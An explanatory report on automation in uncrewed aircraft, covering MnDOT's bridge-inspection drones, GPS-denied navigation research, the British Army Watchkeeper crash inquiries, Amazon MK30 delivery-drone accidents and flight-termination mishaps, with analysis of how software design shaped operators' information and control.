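The software treated the loss of GPS as an emergency, although operators expect to lose the signal under a bridge. With the automatic return switched off, the drone would still have been unable to hold its position, and the pilot would have had to correct for every gust by hand, close to concrete and steel. Having the drone land on the spot instead would not be safe over a river. To work safely under a deck, a drone needs a second way to measure its own movement.

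GPS can also give a wrong position while it still has a signal. According to *Long Duration Inspection of GNSS-Denied Environments with a Tethered UAV-UGV Marsupial System* (2025), corrected satellite positioning is accurate to a few centimetres under open sky but can be off by several metres close to a large structure, because the structure blocks some of the satellites. A failsafe that reacts only to a lost signal will not activate when a drone is holding the wrong position beside a bridge pier.

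### An upward camera and flight without GPS

For the second phase, in 2016, MnDOT used a prototype of the senseFly albris. Its camera sat at the front of the body instead of underneath, and could turn from straight down to straight up. *Improving the Quality of Bridge Inspections Using Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (Wells and Lovelace, 2018) explains that, to fly without GPS, the drone used the usual gyroscopes and accelerometers, and software that tracked its movement over the ground by comparing successive pictures from a downward-facing camera. Other sensors measured the distance to nearby surfaces, and the pilot could have the drone keep a set distance from a wall.

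The albris's extra onboard software let the pilot fly under a bridge deck, which the SkyRanger's simpler software had prevented. The albris could stay there because it kept some information about its position when it lost GPS. It still needed a capable pilot, and Wells and Lovelace found in the second phase that piloting skill matters more without GPS.

The team tried the albris on four more structures, including the Blatnik Bridge, a steel arch bridge nearly 8,000 feet long between Minnesota and Wisconsin. MnDOT estimated that a conventional inspection there would take four snoopers, an 80-foot lift and eight days, and cost about $59,000, while a drone inspection would take five days and cost $20,000. But a drone could not clean a surface or tap concrete to find hollow spots, and inspectors still have to examine some parts by hand, such as steel members whose failure could bring down the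 bridge.

### A drone that can touch the bridge

The albris needed about five feet of clearance on every side, which ruled out many culverts, the gaps between beams and the insides of box girders (hollow beams that support a deck). For these spaces, the third phase added the Flyability Elios, a drone inside a carbon-fibre cage that rotates freely around it. The Elios could hit an obstacle at 13 feet per second and keep flying. Pilots rolled it along the undersides of decks and the ledges of beams, which saved battery power and kept the camera at a constant distance.

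The Elios had less automation than the albris. It could not fly a stored route, so a pilot flew it by hand throughout, using live video. It had no software to avoid collisions, but its cage made them harmless, so it could enter tight spaces. The cage appeared in every picture, and its weight helped limit flights to about ten minutes. The propellers also stirred up dust that spoiled the video. Even so, Wells and Lovelace judge that the two drones together could inspect nearly all of a bridge.

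The third phase covered 39 bridges, 17 of them with the Elios. Wells and Lovelace compare the costs of drone and conventional inspection for 12 cases and report an average saving of 40 per cent, mostly from closing fewer lanes and renting less access equipment. They calculated the costs from standard rates, such as $3,000 a day for a snooper with its operator and $300 for a drone.

The 40 per cent saving is on the combined bill, which fell from $85,390 to $50,900. One entry, a group of bridges in Maryland, accounts for $21,000 of the saving. Without that entry, the saving is 30 per cent. On one small bridge that was already cheap to inspect, the drone raised the cost from $1,080 to $1,860.

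Using drones raised total working hours from 264 to 273, largely because engineers had to process the images afterwards. Without the Maryland bridges, hours fell from 184 to 153. None of these figures measures how many defects each method missed. Wells and Lovelace consider drones comparable to hands-on inspection in many cases, but they leave that judgement to a qualified inspector at each bridge.

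### Avoiding obstacles by camera

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (Wells and Lovelace, 2021) describes the fourth phase, which included the Skydio 2, a drone that steers around obstacles by itself. Its six 200-degree cameras cover every direction, and an onboard processor turns their images into a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Optional inspection software lets the drone fly within about a foot of an obstacle, close enough to work between bridge beams. The drone cost about $2,500, plus $1,500 a year for the added features.

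Navigating this way also restricted the Skydio 2. It had no lights for working inside a box girder, and it could not fly with any moisture on its navigation cameras. The SkyRanger, which could not go under a deck, had worked in the rain.

The team also returned to the Blatnik Bridge, where six people had spent a week in the second phase and covered only a small part of the main spans. This time, two people using a larger Intel drone on preplanned routes covered all of them in less than a day. Wells and Lovelace credit both better technology and experience, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from automation. *Drone Technology Enhances Bridge Inspections* (MnDOT, 2022) reports that the agency bought 33 new drones in 2021.

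### Autonomous inspection without GPS

California's transportation department, Caltrans, has since funded a drone that can fly an entire inspection without GPS. *Autonomous Drone Prototype for Bridge Inspection and Maintenance* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the operator makes most decisions before take-off. An engineer places virtual cameras around a 3D model of the bridge and previews what each would show. Someone then carries the drone around the bridge while it records a map for navigation, and the team lines up the map with the model.

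In flight, the drone estimates its position from a pair of cameras and its motion sensors. Small errors in this estimate add up, so the software compares the camera images with the stored map to correct the drift. Another program plans a path to the next viewpoint 30 times a second, avoiding anything in the way.

The team first tested the drone indoors, on a route with a deliberate collision risk between two of the three viewpoints. The drone reached all three, with average position errors between 8 and 20 centimetres. It then reached five viewpoints at each of two bridges. At a concrete bridge, its images showed corrosion and efflorescence, a salt deposit that water leaves on concrete.

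A steel truss bridge was harder because poor light and a lack of distinctive visual features made the drone's position estimate drift. The team therefore kept the drone to about 1.3 metres above the deck. Wind also disturbed the flights, and the contrast between the dark underside of a bridge and the bright surroundings made both navigation and images worse. Su and colleagues recommend adding lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and GPS where it is available.

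During the flights, the operator only started the take-off and landing, told the drone when to move to the next viewpoint and stood ready to send an emergency stop. This takes far less skill than flying the albris or Elios by hand, but it also leaves less room to improvise. An operator who noticed a suspicious stain between two viewpoints would have had to add a viewpoint or switch to a different control mode to look closer. Most choices about what to inspect under the bridge are therefore made at the planning stage.

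Other projects navigate mainly by lidar. *LiDAR-based Quadrotor Autonomous Inspection System in Cluttered Environments* (2025) describes a drone that untrained pilots can operate without satellite navigation. A person assigns the inspection tasks, and the drone carries them out by itself.

Drones are also beginning to take measurements by touch. In *Autonomous Aerial Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), researchers used the Elios 3, a successor to MnDOT's caged drone, in a test hall without satellite navigation at the University of Twente. Software guided the drone over the last one to two metres to a steel air duct to take an ultrasonic measurement with a magnetic probe.

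Drone size remains a problem inside box girders. Römer (2026), in *Wie eine Mini-Drohne Risse im Beton aufspürt*, describes an autonomous drone from Ruhr University Bochum for hollow spaces that nothing bigger than a football can enter. The first prototype, eight centimetres across, was agile but had too little room for a large enough battery and other essential parts, so the team built a somewhat larger one.

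The drone has to get close because cracks become critical at a width of 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. With a 60-degree lens and a picture 4,000 pixels wide, a 0.2-millimetre crack fills a whole pixel only when the camera is within about 0.7 metres of it.

A plain concrete interior may also give the cameras too little to navigate by. *Not Losing Your Way* (2026) notes that a drone using only cameras and motion sensors cannot reliably track its position through a long stretch without distinctive visual features. Lidar has similar trouble in a tunnel whose shape barely changes along its length, and dust affects both. The paper proposes that the drone make its own landmarks by dropping markers on the ground or marking the walls as it goes.

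## The Watchkeeper crash inquiries

The British Army's Watchkeeper surveillance aircraft flew entirely under software control from take-off to landing. Five Watchkeepers crashed in Britain between October 2014 and June 2018. The official inquiries drew on flight logs, and one inquiry reproduced parts of the landing software's specification. These records make it possible to follow some of these crashes a fraction of a second at a time and compare what the software calculated with what the crew saw and could still command.

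Watchkeeper was 6.5 metres long with an 11-metre wingspan, weighed up to 500 kilograms and carried a radar and cameras. Thales UK won the contract in 2005 and led the programme, while the Israeli company Elbit Systems designed the aircraft. The Army began flying it in 2014 and took it to Afghanistan that August.

### Two computers between the crew and the controls

The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) describes how the system divides control between the crew and the onboard flight computer. A pilot, a payload operator and a commander sit in a 20-foot container. They use a keyboard and mouse to give most commands, such as to follow a route or fly to a particular position and height. The flight computer has full authority over the control surfaces, so the crew can influence them only through such commands.

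Each order goes first to a ground flight control computer, which checks that the aircraft would clear the terrain, stay in permitted airspace and remain within gliding distance of an emergency landing site. The onboard computer then makes its own check and accepts only valid commands, which protects the aircraft if the ground computer malfunctions. A few safety-critical functions, including aborting a landing and cutting the engine, have dedicated keys. If the aircraft stops receiving the ground computer's signals, it follows its lost-link procedure and eventually flies to an emergency landing site.

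These checks can stop a mistyped height from sending the aircraft into a hill. They do not test whether the aircraft's sensor readings are correct, and false readings were central to two of the crashes.

The onboard computer contains two computers in one box, called side A and side B. Both receive every input and process it at the same time, but only the active side, normally A, moves the controls. A monitoring circuit switches to the other side if it detects a problem. If both sides fail, a reversionary mode is meant to keep the aircraft straight and level until the system resets.

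The second computer helps when the first one fails. It does not protect against a false sensor reading or a mistake in the landing rules, because both computers use the same inputs and follow the same rules.

### How the software detects a landing

Ground-detection logic is the set of rules software uses to decide that an aircraft has landed. After Watchkeeper touches down, its software moves the tail surfaces to push the nose down, which presses the nose wheel onto the runway for steering. The software then idles the engine. Watchkeeper has no wheel brakes, so a hook on the aircraft catches a cable laid across the runway to stop it. If the tail surfaces move the same way in the air, the aircraft dives.

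An early prototype had a mechanical switch on the main wheels that showed when they were carrying weight. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), Thales preferred to detect landings with software, because such switches had sometimes failed on the earlier Hermes 450 and rough landing strips could damage them. Watchkeeper kept a switch on the nose wheel, but only to stop the laser and radar from operating on the ground. The landing software did not use it.

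Instead, the software looked for a touchdown in the aircraft's height and movement. Two laser altimeters measured the height. When they gave less than 1 metre, the software opened a "ground touch window", a short period in which it could register a touchdown. It then applied this test:

a − q > 7, for at least 0.1 seconds.

Here *a* is the change in vertical acceleration from normal gravity, in metres per second squared, and *q* is the pitch rate in degrees per second. The pitch rate is negative when the nose is falling. When the main wheels hit a runway, the jolt makes *a* positive and the nose begins to drop. For example, an *a* of 3 and a *q* of −5 give 8, which passes the test.

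A fast enough drop of the nose can pass the test without any jolt. At −12 degrees per second, any value of *a* above −5 passes. The aircraft could be pushing over into a dive, with everything on board at half its normal weight, and the software would still register a touchdown.

The software next checked for a bounce, or "air jump". It registered one if the aircraft was noticeably lighter than normal just after touchdown. When *a* rose to about 1, as it would when the aircraft settled back onto its wheels, the software registered the end of the bounce and set its status to "on ground".

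A timer limited the damage from a false touchdown. If the aircraft did not reach the next stage of landing, a free roll along the runway, within 2.8 seconds of the window opening, the software aborted the landing and made the aircraft climb away. This was one of 20 conditions that could cause an automatic abort. The crew could override some individually, or all of them with a setting called Master Override, which did not disable the crew's own abort key.

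### WK031 and the longer detection window

WK031 crashed at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, on 16 October 2014. A contractor crew was flying it, including two experienced former RAF pilots, according to UAS Vision's *Watchkeeper Crash at West Wales Airport*. The weather worsened during the flight, and the crew used overrides to make sure the aircraft would land. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that the aircraft pitched sharply nose-down while still 10 to 15 feet above the runway.

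Besides suppressing aborts, Master Override raised the height at which the ground touch window opened from 1 metre to 20 metres if the laser altimeters failed or disagreed late in the approach. The aircraft was then relying on a less exact GPS height, and with a 1-metre limit it might have reached the runway before the window opened. The change also left much more time for the movement test to give a false result. On a normal approach at 55 knots, with the descent angle halved from 3 to 1.5 degrees in the last 7 metres, the aircraft spends about 1.4 seconds below 1 metre and 18 seconds below 20 metres. WK031 met turbulence in that longer period, and the software registered a false touchdown.

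The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, issued safety advice in February 2015. The Army resumed flying Watchkeeper in March, and Thales set out possible modifications in June. The inquiry's findings did not become public until August 2016, after a second Watchkeeper had crashed in much the same way.

### WK006 and the landing at 325 feet

On 2 November 2015 an Army crew launched WK006 from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire, in fog that cut visibility to 150 metres. One purpose of the flight was to show two newly trained operators how the system worked in poor weather. The pilot had 48 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper and the captain had 92. When the crew brought the aircraft back that afternoon, the cloud base was below 100 feet. The ground radar that normally guides a landing was not working, so the aircraft had to land by GPS.

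The problem began at the "connect point", where the landing sequence starts and the laser altimeters switch on. The aircraft was about 110 metres up, beyond the altimeters' maximum range of 80 metres. The lasers reflected off cloud just below it, the altimeters gave heights of less than a metre, and the software opened the ground touch window.

The aircraft should then have aborted automatically for flying too close to the ground, but the crew had overridden that abort before the approach. Their reference cards advised this in low cloud, because cloud often triggered the abort falsely. The software registered no touchdown this time, and after 2.8 seconds the timer aborted the landing and the screen showed "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". The crew gave the land command again, expecting the aircraft to resume its approach, but it turned towards the start of the landing route. They then aborted manually.

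On the second approach, the lasers again reflected off cloud. This time the software registered a touchdown and a bounce while the aircraft was still more than 300 feet above the ground, before the timer again aborted the landing.

The crew consulted the authorising officer, a contractor with 435 hours on Watchkeeper, and switched on Master Override. This removed the timer, which had just stopped the software from completing a false landing.

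| Time | Height | Events on the final approach |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 362 ft | The lasers read 0.34 m and 0.94 m, and the ground touch window opens |
| 15:49:47.2 | | The software registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
| 15:49:48.8 | | The timer runs out, but Master Override prevents an abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 325 ft | The software sets its status to "on ground" |
| 15:50:25.5 | 136 ft | The software rejects both laser readings as inconsistent |
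| 15:50:46.5 | 23 ft | The software starts its post-landing actions, and the tail pushes the nose down |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 ft | The aircraft hits the runway 35 degrees nose-down |

The aircraft was flying normally when its software registered a landing at 325 feet. It had reached the connect point slightly above the 3-degree descent path, so the software lowered the nose to reach it. The nose fell at up to 12 degrees per second, which passed the touchdown test. The aircraft's apparent weight dropped as it pushed over, and the software counted this as a bounce. When the aircraft levelled out and its apparent weight rose again, the software set its status to "on ground".

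At 136 feet, the software rejected the laser height readings after comparing them with each other and with the aircraft's other height data. But it had no rule for revisiting a decision based on the rejected readings, so the "on ground" status remained. Comparing the laser readings with GPS or barometric height at the connect point would have revealed an error of more than 100 metres before the window opened.

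The crew could still have saved the aircraft by aborting in the 57 seconds after the system wrongly registered a landing, while the aircraft was flying a normal descent. The abort key worked throughout, and any abort would have reset the status to "in air". Once the nose began to drop, the crew had about a second and a half, too little time to understand what was happening from a screen and send an abort over a data link.

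The crew had little reason to act sooner from what their screens showed. The message "Air Jump" appeared briefly, during a state that lasted 2.2 seconds on the final approach. Its meaning, that the software had registered a touchdown in mid-air, would not have been obvious to a crew who did not know the detection rules in detail. They had also seen the timeout caution on both earlier approaches, when the aircraft had simply climbed away.

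The crew also had time to wait, since the aircraft could have flown for about seven more hours at the average rate of fuel use given in the inquiry. The captain felt pressure to land within the agreed period, but WK006 was the only aircraft still due at the airfield, and the Defence Safety Authority's inquiry panel concluded that the airfield would probably have granted an extension. Waiting indefinitely would still have caused problems, because the crew did not expect the weather to improve soon and had not practised recovering the aircraft in the dark.

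The panel named three causes: the cloud, the use of laser heights at the connect point, and software logic it called "flawed". It listed the decision to fly in the forecast conditions as a contributory factor. Its main recommendation was to change the software so that it could not register a landing or start post-landing actions while the aircraft was in the air. It also advised finding out whether crews could plan a landing route that avoided the sudden descent at the connect point, which would need no new software.

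Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, warned that flying with the existing logic still carried "an undefined safety risk", according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). He also rejected Thales's description of Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. The description is relevant to the crew's decision to fly because they had planned the flight partly to demonstrate the system in bad weather.

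### WK042 and water in the airspeed probes

WK042 crashed into Cardigan Bay on 3 February 2017 during a trial of a de-icing system. In the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018), the panel concluded that water had very likely blocked the airspeed probes. Some of it probably entered as droplets from cloud and rain, and some condensed inside the unheated parts of the tubes. Janes, a defence publication, instead attributed the crash to icing in an airspeed probe. The crew had been looking for icing conditions, but the aircraft never indicated any, and its camera showed no significant ice on the visible parts. The camera could not see the front edges of the wings or tail, but it showed no ice building up on other parts exposed to the airflow, such as the arrestor hook.

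These probes, called pitot probes, are forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The computer subtracts the static pressure, that of the undisturbed air, to find the airspeed:

v = √(2(p_total − p_static)/ρ),

where ρ is air density. If water plugs the tube, the total pressure behind the plug stays the same, while the static pressure still changes with height. The airspeed reading then rises when the aircraft climbs and falls when it descends, whatever its real speed.

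At Watchkeeper's speeds, small changes in height cause large errors. The difference between the two pressures is only about 580 pascals at 60 knots. If an aircraft with a fully plugged probe climbs 50 feet from about 3,300 feet, the static pressure drops by about 170 pascals and the reading rises to 68 knots. A 50-foot descent lowers the reading to 51 knots, and a 200-foot climb raises it to 88 knots, above the aircraft's 85-knot limit. WK042 stalled at about 43 knots, so a false reading could easily hide a dangerous loss of speed.

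The aircraft had two probes, each feeding two measuring units, which gave the software four airspeed readings. The software rejected readings that differed too much from one another or from a reference value calculated from the pitch, throttle, engine speed and air density. It could use estimates in place of sensor readings for the aircraft's angle to the airflow, but it always used the probes for airspeed. If it rejected all four readings, it flew the aircraft using their average.

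The first caution about the probes came at 10:39, while the aircraft was climbing, and cleared after 14 seconds. At 8,800 feet the wind reached the permitted limit, and the crew began to descend through more cloud, then sleet and rain. Further cautions appeared from about 10:57. From 11:05 the aircraft pitched up and down repeatedly. Each cycle lasted about 27 seconds and covered about 200 feet.

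The panel reconstructed how this could happen. When the speed reading was too high, the software reduced power and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, which raised the false reading further while the real speed fell. When a blockage briefly cleared or the software rejected a reading, the indicated speed dropped sharply. The software then added power and lowered the nose, the aircraft descended, and the cycle began again.

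The false readings also triggered flight envelope protection. When the indicated speed came within 1 metre per second of the stall, the software opened the throttle fully and levelled the nose. It did much the same when the aircraft's angle to the airflow seemed too high. The software blocked all commands from the ground until the readings were back within limits. The aircraft made one such manoeuvre at 11:02, then 33 or 34 more in about ten minutes (two charts in the inquiry differ by one).

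The aircraft rejected some commands, but the panel found that the protection manoeuvres had little or no effect on the pitching and were not a factor in the crash. Many of the manoeuvres ended before the aircraft reached the commanded pitch. The crew could not get the aircraft to descend further during most of the pitching, but they apparently kept control of its direction. They used "fly to coordinate" commands to hold it over a danger area at sea, which the panel judged the safest choice, and nobody was hurt in the crash.

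Refusing commands during these manoeuvres makes sense when the aircraft is close to a stall. An aircraft stalls at a higher speed when it banks, so a turn ordered at that moment could cause the stall. But on WK042 the protection relied on the same false airspeed as the rest of the software, so it sometimes acted when there was no danger. At 11:15, the aircraft's true airspeed fell below its stall speed while the software's airspeed reading was much higher. No protection manoeuvre began, the left wing dropped by more than 70 degrees, and the aircraft fell into the sea.

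The commander suspected that both probes were blocked, though mountain winds also seemed a possible cause of the pitching. The crew's reference cards linked uncontrollable pitching to a failure of the airspeed sensors. The crew therefore had a largely correct explanation while the aircraft was still flying, but no direct command they could use to act on it.

In a crewed aircraft with unreliable airspeed, pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and set a pitch angle and engine power known to give a safe speed. The panel found that the pitch and engine speed on the Watchkeeper crew's screens were correct, so the crew had the readings they needed to do this, but they could not take over from the autopilot. Setting pitch and power directly might have helped during the seven minutes or so between 11:05 and around 11:12, when something probably jammed or damaged the left tail surface. After that,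 even a pilot with direct control might have lost the aircraft, and the panel could not rule out that the tail problem contributed to the final loss of control.

Direct control would have required some form of stick and throttle, and steering a pitching aircraft over a delayed link is difficult. A simpler remedy would have been a command to ignore the airspeed probes and hold a chosen pitch and power. The software already calculated a reference value without the probes and used it to check their readings, but it could not use that value to fly when all the readings were bad. An estimated speed would have been less accurate than a working probe, but there was little reason to trust the average of four rejected readings.

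The crew's best opportunity may have come earlier, after the caution at 10:39, when they could have left the cloud. But the caution lasted 14 seconds and gave them little reason to abandon a trial whose purpose was to fly in cloud. They also had no time limit to follow. The panel said it could not state how long Watchkeeper could safely fly in cloud or rain, although the designers had a large store of flight data they could have used to work out a limit.

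### WK043 and a failed flight computer

WK043 fell into Cardigan Bay on 24 March 2017, seven weeks after the previous crash and about 20 minutes into a training flight in fair weather. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200763* records that the flight was part of converting an Army student to the aircraft, and that the crew came from the Army, Thales and a Thales–Elbit joint venture.

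Janes attributes the crash to a suspected computer failure in the flight-control system that disabled a back-up component. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* adds that the official investigation found that inadequate training contributed.

The suspected fault on WK043 was in the computer itself, whereas WK006's computer had worked as specified and WK042's had acted on bad data. Every flight command from the crew passes through that computer, so they depend on the back-up if it fails. If the back-up fails too, they can do little beyond trying to restore the system. Training matters most in those few moments, because the crew have to recognise the failure quickly and know which commands still work.

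The Ministry of Defence briefly stopped flying Watchkeeper after the two crashes and resumed trials in early July, a spokesman told The Register (*Two drones, two crashes in two months*, 2017). The ministry had not announced the crashes when they happened.

### WK050 and the engine cut

WK050 crashed near Aberporth on 13 June 2018 after its ground-detection logic failed in the opposite way to WK006's. The aircraft touched down, but the software did not register the landing in time and automatically started a go-around for another attempt. The crew saw on the video that the aircraft was leaving the runway for the grass and cut the engine, but by then the aircraft was climbing. It glided beyond the airfield and hit a tree near a primary school.

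The crew cut the engine, one of the few commands that had a direct and immediate effect. This would have been a sensible way to stop an aircraft running across grass, but they did not realise that the software had switched from landing to taking off. The software's go-around might have worked if they had not intervened, though the situation arose because the software had failed to register the landing.

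The crash is a strong argument against simply giving operators more powerful overrides. WK042's crew understood much of the problem but had no suitable command. WK050's crew did have a powerful command, but they misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. A clear "GOING AROUND" message would have helped them more than any extra control. It would have had to reach them at once, because an aircraft on the runway can be climbing and need its engine a few seconds later.

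### What the crews and Thales knew

The crews' instructions were incomplete and sometimes confusing. The technical manual and the reference cards differed on the procedure for landing in low cloud, which WK006's crew had prepared before take-off to use. The software also had a known error that swapped the landing overrides for altitude deviation and ground proximity. Operators can learn to work around such an error, but it adds to what they have to remember when deciding which protection to switch off.

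More training could not have taught crews about software behaviour that Thales did not know about. After WK042 crashed, the Defence Safety Authority's panel examined data from a January 2016 flight on which both probes had given false readings. The software had rejected many of these readings, as designed, but had kept some that it should have rejected according to Thales's technical note. The designers then found further conditions in the software that Thales had not known about. Thales's explanation of the system, which formed part of the safety case for flying it, was therefore incomplete.

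An earlier warning came in July 2012, when a Watchkeeper repeatedly levelled off during its climb. Detailed data showed that a moving blockage in one probe had disturbed the airspeed reading enough to cause this, even though the other probe was working. The designers later changed the rules for rejecting readings, heated the probes continuously and had maintenance crews clear them regularly. These measures reduced the risk from a single blocked probe, but did not give the aircraft a safe way to fly when both were blocked.

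Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, saw common themes in the crashes of WK042, WK043 and WK050. He criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper worked and for making too little use of simulation and flight data. According to Janes, he also accused them of "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper". The inquiries into WK042 and WK043, published in April 2019, recommended more than 50 changes between them.

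Simulation could have helped with several of these failures. Without risking an aircraft, engineers could have given the landing software a laser height reading of half a metre when the simulated aircraft was at 110 metres, or blocked both probes in a simulated climb. Crews could have practised the same cases and learned what "Air Jump" meant at 300 feet. They would also have discovered which commands were missing, though adding them would have required a software change.

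On balance, lack of information explains more of these accidents than lack of control. The crews of WK006 and WK050 had commands that could have changed the outcome, and would probably have acted differently if they had known what the software was doing. WK042 is the clearest case of missing control, because its commander had identified the likely fault but still could not tell the aircraft how to fly without airspeed data. The design shaped both kinds of failure, because engineers had decided which software states appeared on the screen and which commands the crew could give.

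The Army kept Watchkeeper in service after these crashes and in 2020 used it to watch for small boats crossing the English Channel. In November 2024 the defence secretary, John Healey, told Parliament that the remaining aircraft would be retired, saying that technology had overtaken them. They were due to leave service by March 2025.

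## Other accident investigations and accident statistics

In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones registered landings while still in the air, much as British Army Watchkeepers had years before, so the fault is not unique to Watchkeeper. Accidents to other aircraft are more varied. In some, the operator made the decisive mistake, and in a few, the operator saved the aircraft when its software put it at risk.

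### Two motor shutdowns at Amazon's test range

Amazon's MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane at about 67 miles per hour and drops its package from about 13 feet, all without a pilot's commands. On 16 December 2024, at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, an MK30 delivered a package to a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, another MK30 cut power to all of its propellers at 183 feet.

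*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that false lidar readings had led the software to register a landing, citing documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, that Bloomberg reviewed. A recent software update had made the lidar more likely to give false readings in rain. DroneDJ (2025) describes the change as an increase in sensitivity. A more sensitive lidar can detect fainter reflections from the ground, but it can also detect faint reflections from raindrops, and a drop just below the sensor can look like ground at close range.

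Stopping the propellers after touchdown protects anyone who walks up to the drone, but stopping them in the air leaves no time to recover the aircraft. A fall from those heights takes three to four seconds, ignoring air resistance, whereas WK006's crew had 57 seconds in which an abort would have worked.

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a lidar and two "squat switches", metal prongs under its body that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. The software confirmed a landing only if at least two of these three sensors indicated one. A false lidar reading caused by rain would not have been enough, because both prongs stay extended in the air. If each sensor falsely indicated a landing on one flight in 1,000, and the failures were independent, two or more would do so on about three flights in a million.

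It is optimistic to assume that the prongs fail independently, since mud or ice could jam both at once. Watchkeeper's designers had avoided wheel switches partly because such switches had sometimes failed. But jammed prongs usually give a false signal after the drone has been on the ground, while rain affects a lidar in flight. A vote between the two kinds of sensor therefore still protects against either problem alone.

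Amazon has not explained why it removed the prongs. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that they mattered less once Amazon gave up landing in customers' gardens. Amazon called the reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. That objection is partly fair, because nobody tested an MK30 with prongs in the same conditions. However, Amazon's own remedy was to stop relying on a single sensor. It said that the software now used several inputs, so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident, and that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing in March 2025.

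Bloomberg described light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Weather stations can miss a light local shower, so both accounts may be correct. The probable cause statement reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* attributes the loss of engine power to an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and does not mention rain.

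Several sensors help only if they are switched on and the software compares their data properly. An RQ-4B Global Hawk had four navigation units when it left Edwards Air Force Base in California on 21 June 2017. The contractor crew switched off two of them after take-off, which was standard procedure, according to Air Force Times (2018). Less than an hour later, one of the remaining two began producing bad data. The aircraft did not detect this, rolled almost upside down and dived. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B GLOBAL HAWK ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED*, it then exceeded the speed its structure could withstand and broke up in the air. With two units, software can notice a disagreement but needs a third to settle it by majority.

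### Cranes and cables on the route

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on delivery flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. According to the NTSB's narratives, reproduced in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025), Amazon looked for such obstacles by having ground crews scan the surrounding rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday.

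| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Ground crews scan the area and find no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers put up the crane |
| 09:49 | An MK30 on a route planned at about 200 feet hits the crane |
| 09:56 | Another MK30 leaves the delivery centre on the same route |
| 09:58 | It hits the crane, which the crane operator has stopped to inspect |

The crane operator estimated that the boom reached about 197 feet, so the drones would have cleared it by only about three feet even with no measurement errors. The operator estimated that the impacts occurred lower, at 150 to 165 feet.

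Better obstacle detection might have saved both drones. A rule that holds departures when an aircraft disappears on the same route would have kept the second drone on the ground without any new sensor, because it took off more than seven minutes after the first drone's flight data stopped. According to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, Amazon's internal review found no fault in its system, and the company added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions. If the review was right, the drones worked as designed, and the design depended on people noticing every crane beforehand.

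In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. It then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone uses its own sensors to find a clear spot and land there. FLYING reports that another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, within three months.

The most recent crash was on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, Michigan. Gil (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that the drone struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage during take-off and became tangled in power lines. The FAA opened an investigation, and the NTSB told Gil that it had not decided whether to open one, although Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists both agencies as investigating. Neither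 agency has published a cause, so the crash is evidence only that cables remain a hazard for the MK30 a year after Waco.

### Flight termination as the last command

*Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a test flight in which the operator's only useful remaining command was to terminate the flight. On 11 December 2025, a fixed-wing drone was flying over Salisbury Plain with a new navigation module built by its operator. Shortly after launch, the ground control station lost command and control, and the drone flew through its geofence. Attempts to restore navigation failed. The operator checked that the drone was not over a populated area, then terminated the flight, and the drone dropped vertically to the ground.

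A geofence depends on the aircraft's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is wrong, the software can treat the drone as inside the boundary when it is outside. This drone had other navigation sources, including GPS, but the faulty module was also responsible for switching to them, so the fault prevented the switch. The operator has since added fallback logic to the flight control system and a clear alert for bad position data. Nobody established whether the original fault was in hardware or software, and the AAIB relied on the operator's own account.

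Flight termination worked well there because the person who sent the command knew where the drone was. In March 1999, staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada sent a termination command without knowing that a Global Hawk was on a test flight over China Lake in California. According to the RAND study *Innovative Development*, they were testing the termination code for a later exercise. The Global Hawk received the signal and destroyed itself "exactly as designed". The aircraft and its payload were worth about $45 million and included the programme's only complete set of sensors.

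The aircraft's height made such a mistake more likely. Over flat ground, line-of-sight radio signals can reach an aircraft at 5,000 feet from up to about 160 kilometres away, and one at 50,000 feet from up to about 510 kilometres. Air Force procedures for coordinating radio frequencies had not accounted for this longer range. Nobody could tell the aircraft to disregard the signal. A confirmation step would have helped, but it would also have slowed termination in a real emergency and prevented it once the operator's link had failed. The Air Force changed its frequency procedures instead.

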